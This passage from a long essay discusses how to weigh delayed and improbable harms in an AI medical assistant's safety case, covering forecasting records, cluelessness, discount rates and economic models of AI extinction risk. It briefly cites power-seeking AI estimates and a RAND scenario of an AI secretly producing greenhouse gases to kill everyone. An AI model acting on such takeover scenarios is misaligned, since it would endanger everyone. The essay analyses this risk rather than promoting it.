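The nuclear experts showed real foresight over 25 years, giving an average probability of 72% to the changes that happened and 9% to those that didn't. Experts on borders did no better than anyone else, and their errors grew faster. If those errors keep growing at the same rate, border forecasts will be no better than always answering 50% soon after fifty years.

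Tetlock and colleagues openly acknowledge that their study design favored the forecasters. They chose slow-moving subjects and a fairly calm period, and only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) declared themselves nuclear powers. But the forecasters spent only about a minute on each country, and might have done better with more careful work.

Some of route B resembles the topics in this study. Medical schools change their teaching slowly, and once an assessor knows the date of step 2, they can predict much of step 3 from doctors' ages. A simultaneous failure in many hospitals, however, is more like a sudden shock. Tetlock and colleagues compare forecasts of slow change with the work of structural engineers, who can't say when a house will slide down a hill but know that a steep slope and a shallow foundation raise the risk. Similarly, the company's analysts know what raises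 the risk of antibiotic deaths but can't say when the deaths will occur.

The study is of little direct help, though, for a harm with a 2% chance. Forecasters had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, rounding down to zero if they thought zero was closer, so a careful forecaster who believed the risk was 2% would have given the same answer as one who thought the event impossible. About 65% of all answers were zero. Even if forecasters could have answered 2%, Brier scores would barely have distinguished that answer from zero. If the true chance is 2%, the expected score is 0.0196 for an answer of 2% and 0.02 for an answer of zero.

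In 1997, proliferation experts put the chance of nuclear war within 25 years at 11% on average, while the other forecasters put it at 18%. The experts scored better because no war came, but they would have scored worse if one had broken out. Tetlock and colleagues can't tell whether the experts understood the risk or the world was lucky.

### How forecasts about AI turned out

Recent forecasts about AI cover much shorter periods, and many of them have already failed. In 2022, 169 specialists and "superforecasters" (people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests) took part in a tournament on threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes how the first 38 of the 172 questions turned out.

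Superforecasters and specialists both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across four questions on AI progress, superforecasters assigned the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists assigned them 24.6%. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes in 2024, but the median specialist had expected 600,000.

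An assessor can't draw a general rule from a handful of questions that AI will improve faster than expected and spread through hospitals more slowly than expected. Hospitals also don't buy software the way energy companies build carbon-capture plants. Faster progress would affect route B in both directions, since hospitals would come to rely on a better system sooner, but that system might fail less often.

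Individual forecasters did no better than if they had assumed that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, though not clearly better than extrapolating the trend. A company should therefore ask several people for estimates and compare their answers with a plain extrapolation. It can't easily tell whose long-run forecasts to trust, because the Forecasting Research Institute found no relation between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-run risk.

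*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists in the same tournament were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI. Neither group changed the other's views much in four months of argument, even with incentives to share their best reasons. A single probability in a safety case may therefore depend heavily on whom the company asked.

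### Cluelessness

In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), James Lenman argues that we have hardly any idea which acts have the best consequences overall, because almost any act changes who is born later, and with it everything those people do. In his example, a bandit in ancient Germany spares a pregnant woman on a whim, and two thousand years later her descendants include Hitler. Lenman offers this as an objection to judging acts only by their consequences. A company could use the same argument to justify leaving deaths in 2055 out of a safety case, on the grounds that nobody knows what a release will lead to by then.

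In *Cluelessness*, Greaves (2016) accepts that distant effects are enormous and mostly unpredictable. Helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds, some of them conceive different children as a result, and the differences spread through later generations. These effects don't fade, and they don't actually cancel out. If each of *n* effects is equally likely to add or subtract one unit of good, the typical size of the total grows with √*n*, so 10,000 such effects typically leave an imbalance of roughly 100.

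According to Greaves, the unforeseeable effects of an act cancel in expectation. Helping an old lady could lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but it is equally plausible that walking past her would. Someone deciding what to do should give these two possibilities equal probability, so they add nothing to the difference in expected value. A company deciding whether to release an AI medical assistant can likewise ignore the chance that the release will change who meets whom and produce a dictator, since withholding the assistant could do the same.

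The antibiotic deaths are different because extra prescribing breeds resistance, and there is no equally good reason to think that it would reduce resistance. Greaves counts even an extremely unlikely effect as foreseeable when making decisions, as long as the choice changes its probability in a definite way, and by that standard a harm with a 2% chance in thirty years is foreseeable.

Greaves calls her other, harder class of cases complex cluelessness. For example, charities that hand out mosquito nets save children's lives, but this also changes the size of the population for decades, and there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad. The reasons on each side are of different kinds, so nobody can assume that they balance. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that the problem is worse than she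 believes. Greaves admits that she can't state exactly when equal probabilities are justified. But the antibiotic estimate doesn't assume equal probabilities, because there is evidence about which way the effect goes.

The release as a whole may still be a complex case, because its benefits have distant effects too. Patients whom the assistant saves will work, raise children and perhaps discover new drugs, and the assistant might give doctors more time for research. It would be unfair for reviewers to count the deaths of 2055 but none of these effects, so both sides should meet the same standard. A distant benefit counts if somebody can identify its type and route and show that the release makes it more likely. A company that dismisses the antibiotic deaths as too remote can't then justify the release with cures that its models may help to find in the 2050s.

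Reviewers who did all this might still be unable to say whether the release would be good overall. Greaves considers whether a rational person in this position should hold a range of probabilities. If releasing looks better on some of them and withholding looks better on others, the most permissive rule she discusses allows either choice, and the strictest allows neither. A safety case doesn't require judging every consequence, however. The developer has to persuade reviewers that the harms are acceptable, and it can't do that by saying that nobody knows what will happen.

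### The complaint about invented numbers

Sceptics also object that assessors make up the probabilities they multiply. In a well-known example of the method, Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) multiplies six probabilities, all his own judgements, to get about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. Carlsmith later raised this estimate to more than 10%.

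Two writers in Breakthrough Journal urge readers to examine the assumptions and mathematics behind "seemingly precise and empirical claims about catastrophic risk". They discuss a 2025 study by RAND, an American research organisation, on whether AI could cause human extinction. RAND ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few warheads, but thought AI might secretly produce enough powerful greenhouse gases to kill everyone. The writers ask why an AI able to take over that much industry couldn't also build more warheads. Attaching a number to either scenario would have hidden this inconsistency.

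The forum post *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* suggests that long-range forecasts are closer to opinion polls than to predictions. This seems right about many of them. A poll of informed people still has some value, but a company shouldn't present it as a measurement.

If the company omits route B from its calculation, it treats the chance as zero, and nobody has evidence for zero either. The analysts can answer much of the complaint by giving a range, such as 0.66% to 6.1%, and by showing their estimate for each step. Tetlock and colleagues illustrate why the steps matter. In 1997, one forecaster might have thought that North Korea had only a 20% chance of surviving, and a 90% chance of building the bomb within ten years if it did. Another might have reversed the two figures. Both would have reported an 18% chance of a nuclear-armed North Korea, despite disagreeing sharply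 about each step.

The analysts can also work backwards from the decision. To bring route B down to 0.1% by changing step 5 alone, the company would have to cut that step's probability from 25% to 1.25%. Reviewers could then ask for evidence that hospitals would recover from nearly 99 in every 100 mass failures. About 240 realistic drills, all ending in recovery, would support that figure with 95% confidence, provided that the staff taking part couldn't diagnose unaided, as in year 30.

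Setting an upper bound takes even fewer guesses, because the chance of a whole chain can't exceed the chance of its last step once the earlier ones have happened. If the company could show that hospitals would fail to recover no more than once in a thousand times, route B would be at most 0.1% likely, whatever medical schools did. Showing this by testing alone would take about 3,000 successful drills, so the company would probably also have to rely on engineering, for instance by keeping a second system that shares no software with the first.

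None of these methods will work for some routes, because nobody can give evidence for any step or say whether the release would make it more or less likely. An assessor should describe such a route without putting a number on it, and the decision rule for unknown probabilities then determines how much weight it gets. The antibiotic deaths are much easier to forecast. The company needs to know how many extra courses of antibiotics its assistant will lead to, which it can estimate from a prescribing test and the expected number of users. It also needs to know roughly how many deaths a million extra courses cause, which epidemiologists can study by comparing places that prescribe at different rates.

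## Discounting harms because they come later

A reviewer can agree that deaths in year 30 count against a release and still give them less weight than deaths next year. Economists routinely do this with a discount rate, which reduces the weight of a benefit or harm for each year it is delayed. At a yearly rate of *r*, a harm *t* years away has 1/(1 + *r*)ᵗ times the weight of an equal harm today.

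In the illustrative release, the hospital diagnosis system causes one expected death in its first year (route A) and 200 in year 30 (route B). Discounted at 3% a year, the 200 deaths count as 82, and at 7% they count as 26. Route B would weigh less than route A only at a discount rate above about 19%, which is far higher than the rates governments use.

The discount rate can still change the decision, because the system also saves lives, starting immediately. Suppose its better diagnoses save five patients a year for thirty years. Without discounting, the 201 deaths outweigh the 150 lives saved. At 3%, the lives saved count as 98 and the deaths as 83, so the release looks beneficial. Reviewers who agreed on every forecast could disagree about the release because they used different rates.

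### The Ramsey rule

Most governments that justify their rate in detail start from a formula that goes back to Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician who asked in 1928 how much a country should save. The formula gives the value today of an extra pound in the future, and it has three ingredients:

- Pure time preference, δ, is the part of the rate that rests on lateness alone. It reduces the weight of wellbeing at time *t* by a factor of e^(−δt).
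- Growth, *g*, is the yearly rise in consumption per person. After *t* years, people consume e^(gt) times as much as now.
- Aversion to inequality, η, describes how quickly an extra pound loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, a pound matters half as much to someone with twice the income, and if η is 2, it matters a quarter as much. In general, its value is proportional to consumption raised to the power −η.

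The weight of a pound at time *t*, compared with a pound today, is the product of the two effects:

e^(−δt) × (e^(gt))^(−η) = e^(−(δ + ηg)t)

So the discount rate is δ + η*g*. According to *Findings and Recommendations Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026), the British government currently sets δ at 0.5%, η at 1 and *g* at 2%. It adds 1% for the chance that some upheaval wipes out a project's benefits, which brings the total to 3.5%.

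More than half of that discount rate comes from economic growth, and only a seventh from impatience. Each part rests on different arguments, some of which don't apply to deaths.

### Impatience

People are impatient about their own lives. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of experiments in which adults discounted the future by about 33% a year on average, though the estimates vary enormously. Macroeconomic models typically use about 5%. At 33%, route B would count as 0.04 of a death, and the prompt fault would outweigh it.

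But a participant in these experiments who takes a smaller reward today gives up only their own larger reward later, while the hospital company would be trading away other people's lives. Ramsey himself called it "ethically indefensible" to give later enjoyments less weight than earlier ones, and he attributed the habit to a weak imagination.

Derek Parfit imagined a person who leaves broken glass in a wood, where a child steps on it many years later. The delay doesn't make the injury less serious or the carelessness more excusable. In *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992), Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen describe a young adult about to die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted a second dessert. At a pure time preference of 1% a year, one death in Cleopatra's day would have counted for more than hundreds of millions of deaths now.

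The economist William Nordhaus defends a higher rate on practical grounds. Nicholas Stern's report to the British government on climate change had set δ at 0.1%. In his 2007 review of the report, Nordhaus preferred 1.5%, partly because he thought governments should match the returns that people demand when they save. He also calculated that under Stern's assumptions, including a rate near zero, people today should give up more than half of a year's consumption to prevent a flaw in the climate that would reduce the world's consumption by 0.1% every year from 2200 onwards.

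This is a real difficulty for anyone who sets δ close to zero, because the present generation would have to sacrifice so much. But a government can limit that sacrifice directly, without treating later losses as smaller than they are. The company can prevent route B with a much smaller sacrifice, for instance by paying medical schools to keep teaching unaided diagnosis.

Other defenders of pure time preference appeal to special obligations. Kenneth Arrow argued that each generation may favour itself to some extent, much as parents may favour their own children. Parfit allowed that a government may put its own citizens first when it hands out benefits, but not when it inflicts grave harm. If a government tests nuclear weapons in the open air, it can't discount the deaths of foreigners from the fallout. The hospital company is in a similar position, since its own product would cause the deaths.

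Special obligations would hardly affect route B in any case. Most hospital patients are over 30, so most of the people who die in year 30 will already be alive at release, and an obligation to the living covers them too.

### Why growth does not carry over to deaths

If people in thirty years are richer, an extra pound will matter less to them, so it makes sense to discount it. It doesn't follow that their deaths will matter less, because a patient who dies because no doctor can diagnose her gets nothing from living in a richer country.

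Government agencies often put a money value on preventing a death, which they infer from what people pay to avoid small risks. Richer people pay more, so this value grows along with incomes. Suppose a 1% rise in income raises it by ε%. After *t* years, preventing a death is worth e^(εgt) times as much money as it is today. An assessor then discounts that larger sum at the ordinary rate:

e^(εgt) × e^(−(δ + ηg)t) = e^(−(δ + (η − ε)g)t)

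The correct rate for lives is therefore δ + (η − ε)*g*. The table uses the British values (δ = 0.5%, η = 1, *g* = 2%), without the extra 1% for upheavals.

| Rise in the value of a life when income rises 1% (ε) | Rate for lives | Route B's 200 deaths count as |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5% | 95 |
| 0.5% | 1.5% | 128 |
| 1% | 0.5% | 172 |
| 1.5% | −0.5% | 232 |

An assessor who discounts lives at the full money rate assumes that people will pay no more for safety when they are richer, and the evidence is against that. In a 2003 review of pay for dangerous jobs, Kip Viscusi and Joseph Aldy estimated ε, the income elasticity of willingness to pay for safety, at 0.5 to 0.6, and later researchers have often found higher values.

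The model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) implies a still higher ε. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times average annual consumption per person. In his model, the money value of a year of life is the wellbeing in that year divided by the wellbeing from one more dollar. This value rises with income because the extra dollar adds less wellbeing and the year itself gets a little better. With a ratio of six, ε is η + 1/6. The discount rate for lives is then δ − *g*/6, or about 0.2% with the British values.

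The last part of that result gives a year of a rich person's life slightly more weight because it is more enjoyable, and many people would refuse to rank patients this way. If each death is equally bad regardless of the victim's income, ε equals η, growth cancels out, and only pure time preference remains.

This matters more for AI than for most technologies, because AI companies often predict very fast growth. With growth of 10% a year, the Ramsey rate for money would be 10.5%, and a company that wrongly applied it to deaths would count the 200 deaths in route B as 10. Predicting faster growth would lower the count further. With ε equal to η, route B would count as 172 deaths at any rate of growth.

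### Money that earns a return

A company that invests $231,000 today at 5% will have about $1 million in thirty years. If preventing a death costs $1 million both now and in year 30, the company can apparently prevent four later deaths with the money it would take to prevent one now. This looks like a reason to give later deaths a quarter of the weight.

Cowen and Parfit answer that returns on investment are a reason to discount money but not lives, because a life can't earn a return. The argument from investment returns also works only if somebody invests the money for thirty years and then spends it on these patients. If the hospital company pays its profits to shareholders, the patients of year 30 gain nothing from the 5% return. And no sum of money will help patients who are already on the ward if they need doctors who take ten years to train.

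The British government used the return on private investment as its discount rate until 2003, when HM Treasury switched to the Ramsey rule. *Response to the UK Government review of discounting in the Green Book*, by CETEx, a research centre that advises on climate policy, recommends keeping the Ramsey rule.

Supporters of discounting also argue that counting future deaths in full would justify endless delay. Suppose a company discounts the cost of a safety measure but not the deaths it prevents. By waiting a year and investing the money, it could afford a slightly bigger measure and save slightly more people. The same would be true the next year, so the company would always do better by waiting and would never save anyone. American regulators have cited this argument as a reason to discount lives and money at the same rate.

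The puzzle assumes that the company can postpone the measure forever without losing the chance to help. With route B, that chance ends once the older doctors have retired, and the medical assistant breeds resistant bacteria every year the company waits. Including these dates in the calculation gives an assessor a reason to act in time without giving later deaths less weight. Waiting also loses some of its advantage because the monetary value placed on a life grows over time.

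### When nobody knows the right rate

Experts disagree about the right discount rate, and future growth and returns are uncertain. In 1998 the economist Martin Weitzman showed that this uncertainty lowers the rate for distant years. Someone unsure between two rates should average the weights each gives to a future harm, then find the single rate that gives that average.

A company might think the discount rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%. A harm thirty years away keeps 74.2% of its weight at 1% and 13.1% at 7%. The average is 43.7%, equivalent to a constant rate of 2.8%. Route B would then count as 87 deaths, compared with 62 if the company used the midpoint of 4%. Over a hundred years, the weights are 37.0% and 0.1%, and their average of 18.5% is equivalent to a constant rate of only 1.7%, because the 7% case adds almost nothing after that long.

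Brody and Hughston (2018), in *Social Discounting and the Long Rate of Interest*, show that if there are finitely many possible discount rates, the effective rate eventually falls to the lowest. If the possible rates follow an exponential distribution with mean *L*, which has no lowest rate above zero, a harm *t* years away gets a weight of 1/(1 + *Lt*). With a mean of 4%, a harm a century away keeps a fifth of its weight, about ten times as much as at a constant 4%.

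Christian Gollier noticed that averaging future values seems to reverse Weitzman's result. A pound invested now will be worth £1.35 in thirty years at 1%, or £7.61 at 7%. The average of £4.48 corresponds to a rate of 5.1%, and over longer periods this rate rises towards the higher rate, 7%. Gollier and Weitzman later showed together that the two methods agree once they account for how much a pound will matter to people in each case, and that the rate for the distant future then falls.

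Averaging makes good sense when the uncertainty is about a fact, such as whether growth will be high or low. If the 1% and 7% rates instead reflect two camps' moral views, averaging lets the camp that favors 1% decide nearly everything about the distant future, and the other camp could reasonably question that.

Under a falling discount rate, reviewers may reverse an earlier decision merely because time has passed. Brody and Hughston prove that, under standard assumptions about prices, only a constant rate avoids this. But they think a constant rate treats people unfairly. A society that used one could approve a project that helps people in 200 years and reject one that gives the same help in 300.

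### Official rates

HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* sets a general discount rate of 3.5% after inflation. The rate falls to 3.0% for years 31 to 75 and to 2.5% after that. Since 2018, officials have not counted anything beyond 125 years. For risks to life and health, the government leaves out the growth part of the formula and starts at 1.5%, which amounts to assuming that the value of a life grows at the same rate as incomes.

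HM Treasury expanded the guidance in February 2026 with tables of health discount factors and reduced long-term factors. It had also ordered a new review of its whole approach to discounting after several stakeholders raised concerns. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, Freeman and Groom (2026) stress that their work for the review is independent and isn't Treasury policy, so completing it did not by itself change the rates.

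American agencies follow Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guidance on weighing the effects of regulations. The 2003 version uses discount rates of 3%, based on what savers had earned on government bonds, and 7%, based on the average pre-tax return on private capital. In November 2023 the office replaced both with a single rate of 2%, largely because bond yields had fallen, and added lower rates for the distant future. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the office to bring back the 2003 version.

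The table applies each rate to the illustrative release, with its five patients saved every year.

| Rate | Deaths, routes A and B | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 201 | 150 |
| 1.5% (UK, health) | 129 | 120 |
| 2% (US, 2023 version) | 111 | 112 |
| 3% (US, 2003 version, lower rate) | 83 | 98 |
| 3.5% (UK, general) | 72 | 92 |
| 7% (US, 2003 version, higher rate) | 27 | 62 |

A British official using the health rate would conclude that the system kills more people than it saves. An American official would have called it a tie in 2024 and a clear benefit in 2025, though nothing about the system or the patients had changed. A company that discounts should therefore also show its reviewers the undiscounted figures, so they can see whether the decision depends on the rate.

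The British health rate is the best justified of these for a safety case because it doesn't assume that deaths matter less in a richer world. But two-thirds of it is the allowance for upheavals, and that allowance can easily lead to a mistake.

### The chance that nobody survives

Humanity might die out before year 30, leaving nobody for the diagnosis system to harm. Ramsey's followers accept this possibility as a reason to discount later harms even if they reject every other reason, and it is why Stern set δ at 0.1% rather than zero.

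Brody and Hughston think this risk belongs in the estimate of what a project will do, separately from any time preference. That is sensible for route B. The analysts' 2% should already allow for the possibility that no hospital relies on the system by year 30 because of a war or new technology. If they also add 1% a year to the discount rate for upheavals, they count the same possibility twice and wrongly remove about a quarter of the expected deaths.

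Growiec and Prettner examine how the risk of extinction affects people's patience. In their model, each person has a constant yearly chance *m* of dying, humanity has a constant yearly chance *M* of dying out, and nobody has any other reason to discount the future. A selfish person discounts at about *m* + *M*. Somebody who cares equally about all their descendants, in a family that stays the same size, discounts only at *M*, because the family can continue after their own death but not after extinction.

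A rise in *M* therefore makes both people less patient, and Growiec and Prettner conclude that the greater the danger, the less reason people have to pay to prevent it. If the yearly risk *M* is constant, humanity can expect to last about 1/*M* more years, so reducing the risk from 1% to 0.9% adds about 11 years, but reducing it from 2% to 1.9% adds fewer than three.

They offer this partly to explain why governments neglect such risks. Using it as a rule for release decisions would be a mistake, because a release can itself change the risk of extinction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk is 0.1% a year without a release and 1.1% with it. The chance that humanity survives to year 30 falls from 97% to 72%. If the company discounts route B by the risk of extinction, its 200 deaths count as 194 at the lower risk and 144 at the higher one. So the more dangerous the system is, the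 smaller its later harms appear. The count falls by 50 only because those patients would already have died in an extinction caused by the system.

Analysts can avoid this circularity by comparing two complete futures, one with the release and one without, and giving each its own probability of survival. Any extra risk of extinction then counts as a harm of the release. Only risks that the release doesn't change, such as asteroid impacts, can safely go into the discount rate.

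### Economic models of AI risk

Economists who model the risk of extinction from AI mostly compare complete futures. They ask how much risk people should accept in return for the wealth AI might bring, and the answer depends heavily on how much that wealth would be worth.

In Jones's simplest model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction. It is best to continue until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because ten is the ratio of the growth to the risk. For Americans, a year of life starts out worth about six times a year's consumption. If η is 1, it reaches ten times only after forty years, when people are 55 times as rich and have run a 33% risk of extinction. If η is 2, extra wealth loses its value much faster, and it is best to stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%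 instead of 1%, the threshold is five, which Americans have already passed, so they shouldn't use the AI at all.

Jones's 33% figure has no bearing on how to weigh delayed harms. He assumes for simplicity that all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, so the discount rate cancels out. A company therefore can't cite his result to justify a harm that comes decades after the benefit.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, distinguish early disasters from late ones. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity.) They imagine a benevolent planner who chooses between ordinary growth of 1.75% a year and much faster growth under an AI that takes over most decisions and may kill everyone, either immediately or later. They try growth rates under AI from 5% to 40% and discount rates from 0.2% to 5%. The table gives the highest risk the planner would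 accept when η is 1.5 and AI brings growth of 30%.

| Discount rate | Extinction at once | Extinction after 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.08% | 0.08% |
| 1% | 0.22% | 0.35% |
| 3% | 0.28% | 1.24% |
| 5% | 0.28% | 3.34% |

(The text of the paper gives the 3% result for immediate extinction as 0.0028%, but this seems to be a misprint, since the table has 0.0028 as a fraction.)

At a discount rate of 0.2%, the timing of extinction makes little difference to the planner. At 3%, the planner accepts more than four times as much risk if extinction would come fifty years later, almost exactly the increase that fifty years of discounting at 3% would produce. This extra tolerance for risk comes from the discount rate, so anyone who rejects the rate should also reject the extra tolerance.

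Some of the results are hard to accept. If η is 1, with a discount rate of 3% and growth of 30%, the planner would choose the AI even if it were certain to kill everyone after 42 years. Growiec and Prettner prefer values of η above 1, and at 1.5 the planner would choose it only if extinction were at least 196 years away. With no discounting, the planner would never choose it, because in their model an endless future has infinite value, which no finite period of plenty can match.

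Both models use the same parameter, η, to measure how quickly extra wealth loses its value as people get richer and how averse people are to gambling with extinction. Growiec and Prettner admit that the two might be quite different, and they urge caution about their results. Their main conclusion, that the world spends far too little on making AI safe, holds across most of the values they try.

### Delayed benefits shrink too

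A company that discounts route B must also discount the good its system does in later years. Sometimes this makes a release look worse.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, shows the effect clearly. He considers only people who are alive now, and asks when they should want somebody to launch a superintelligent AI that could end ageing. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without it and 1,400 years with it, unless it kills them all. Waiting gives researchers time to make it safer, but people go on dying in the meantime. The best time to wait is

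(1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + δ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *p* is the risk of disaster if the launch happens today, *r* is the rate at which research reduces that risk, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly chances of dying before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the result is negative, it is best to launch at once.

Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. With no pure time preference, the formula gives a wait of about eight months. With a pure time preference of 3%, the wait rises to two years and eight months, because discounting greatly reduces the weight given to the centuries of extra life but barely changes the weight given to the risk of dying at launch.

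Bostrom finds that discounting instead favours an earlier launch if life after the launch would also be much better. With the same risks and a life ten times as good, the best wait is about five months with no discounting, but at a 3% rate it is best to launch immediately, because an impatient person is less willing to put off the better life. Whether a discount rate favours caution therefore depends on when the benefits and harms would arrive.

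The choice of whom to count can matter even more than the discount rate. Bostrom counts only people alive today. Unless AI extended their lives, they would all be dead before a disaster 150 years away, so it would count for nothing even if δ were zero. He presents this way of counting as one perspective among several, and doesn't think it supports any particular policy by itself. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, still reads Bostrom's paper as a case for rushing towards superintelligence, and calls that position abhorrent.

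The hospital company could be inconsistent even over 30 years. Suppose it claims that its system will lead to discoveries that save 250 lives in year 30, the same year that route B kills 200 people. The discoveries outweigh the deaths at any discount rate, since the same discount applies to both. At 7%, they count as 33 lives and 26 deaths. But if the company discounts the deaths as too distant and advertises the discoveries in full, it will be comparing 250 lives with 26 deaths.

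## Giving extra or reduced weight to severe and improbable harms

A reviewer who doesn't discount route B's harm for coming late might still give it more weight because it is so large, or less because it probably won't happen. They might think that ten thousand deaths in one disaster are more than ten times as bad as a thousand, or that a 98% chance that nothing goes wrong is good enough. Risk weighting is any rule that gives severe, improbable or poorly understood outcomes more or less weight than a plain calculation of expected harm would.

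### The case for expected harm

Expected harm is a natural starting point because it favours neither view. A death counts the same whether one person dies or ten thousand do, and halving a probability always halves the weight. It also gives equal weight to cases in which patients face the same individual risk. If ten million people use the hospitals, a 2% chance of 10,000 deaths gives each of them a 1 in 50,000 chance of dying. They would face the same chance if 200 deaths among them were certain.

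Decision theorists usually defend a more general rule, which is to maximise expected utility, where utility is a number for how good an outcome is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) sets out the classic argument, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. They made four assumptions about a rational person's preferences among gambles:

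- Completeness: she can compare any two gambles, even if she is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, she likes X at least as much as Z.
- Continuity: if Y lies between X and Z in her ranking, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
- Independence: if she prefers X to Y, she also prefers a 50% chance of X to a 50% chance of Y, provided the other 50% is the same in both.

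They proved that anyone who meets all four conditions chooses as if she were multiplying utilities by probabilities and adding up the results. But she could meet all four and still think that 10,000 deaths are twenty times as bad as 1,000. Using expected harm therefore requires the further assumption that every death is equally bad.

Another argument appeals to the long run. A regulator who approved a thousand independent systems, each with route B's 2% risk, should expect 20 disasters and would very probably see between 12 and 29. Over that many decisions, actual harm is close to expected harm. The argument is weaker for rarer harms. If each system instead carried route A's risk, the regulator should expect one fatal fault, but would have a 37% chance of seeing none and a 26% chance of seeing two or more.

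Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, concedes that the usual arguments for maximising expected value don't rule out more cautious approaches. He argues instead that each choice belongs to a larger series, and that all but the most cautious people would want the whole series decided by expected value. This is persuasive for a regulator with hundreds of cases to decide, but less so for a company that releases a few major systems, and it fails for a disaster that would end the series.

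### Extra weight for large disasters

An assessor can give large disasters extra weight by raising the number of deaths to a power above 1 before multiplying by the probability. With an exponent of 1.2, chosen only for illustration, the scores are:

- Route A: 0.001 × 1,000^1.2 ≈ 4.
- Route B: 0.02 × 10,000^1.2 ≈ 1,262.

Route B's lead grows from 200-fold to about 317-fold, which is unlikely to change anyone's mind. The exponent has a larger effect when the assessor compares one disaster with many separate deaths. Before multiplying by probability, 10,000 deaths score about 63,000 if they happen in a single event, but only 10,000 if they happen one at a time. An assessor who applied the exponent consistently would accept the separate deaths of 60,000 patients to prevent one disaster that would kill 10,000 people.

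It would be hard to justify this to the 60,000. Supporters of severity weighting can reply that a large disaster does further damage, because hospitals run out of beds and people stop trusting doctors. That is often true, but an assessor can estimate the further damage and add it to the total, where reviewers can check the estimate, rather than hide it in an exponent. An exponent may still be a useful substitute where nobody can estimate the further damage, as with a disaster so large that society might not recover.

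The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's industrial safety regulator, has come to doubt such exponents. Its now-withdrawn *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical sites, mentions research that questioned explicit mathematical "scale aversion". It tells inspectors to rely instead on "potential loss of life", which is the expected number of deaths.

Regulators can also build the extra weight into a limit. *Societal risk criteria*, by the risk consultancy Risktec, describes the usual tool, a chart of how often accidents happen against how many people they kill. Two lines divide the chart into intolerable risks, broadly acceptable risks, and risks in between, which the operator must reduce as far as reasonably practicable. A regulator that is more averse to large accidents draws steeper lines.

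HSE treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The withdrawn guidance extends this limit to larger accidents by dividing it by ten for each tenfold increase in deaths. The limit is then 1 in 100,000 a year for 1,000 deaths and 1 in a million for 10,000. The Dutch nuclear regulator is much stricter about large accidents. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, it sets a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for ten deaths and divides it by 100 for each tenfold increase in deaths. That gives 1 in a billion for 1,000 deaths and 1 in 100 billion for 10,000.

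Route A has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 1,000 people in its first year, which is a hundred times the extended British limit and a million times the Dutch one. Route B's 2% chance, averaged over thirty years, is 1 in 1,500 a year, or nearly 700 times the British limit. Both routes fail badly. (The comparison is rough, because the British limit is for one industrial site and the diagnosis system would operate in many hospitals.)

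### Why a limit for each event misses scattered deaths

HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* describes the concern behind these limits as "large numbers of people being killed in one go". Most of the antibiotic deaths would be too scattered to reach 50 in one event, whatever the total. They also mostly fall outside California's single-incident test.

Regulators have a separate limit for deaths that happen one at a time. It applies to each person's risk, and many regulators set it at 1 in a million a year. But suppose the medical assistant's extra prescriptions kill 30,000 people over thirty years, in a population of two billion. That is 1,000 deaths a year, so each person's annual risk is 1 in 2 million. The harm stays within the limit for individuals because so many people share the risk, and within the limit for accidents because the deaths don't happen together.

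An assessor could avoid this gap by applying a limit to total expected deaths. A severity exponent could make the gap worse, since it gives scattered deaths less weight than the same number of deaths in a single disaster. The assessor could apply the exponent to the thirty-year total instead, but would then have to explain why a patient's death should count for more because a stranger dies in another country ten years later.

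### Extra weight for bad outcomes

Severity weighting changes the badness assigned to a disaster, then multiplies it by the disaster's probability as usual. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), the philosopher Lara Buchak instead changes the multiplication. She allows a rational person to give more weight to what happens if things go badly than to what happens if they go well, even if every death is equally bad.

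Her theory can explain a pattern that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Offered $1 million for certain, or a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing, most people take the certain million. Removing an 89% chance of $1 million from both options leaves a choice between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, and most people then prefer the chance of $5 million. This pair of choices violates independence, because the part removed was the same in both options. No set of utilities can produce both choices, yet many people make them and don't feel foolish afterwards.

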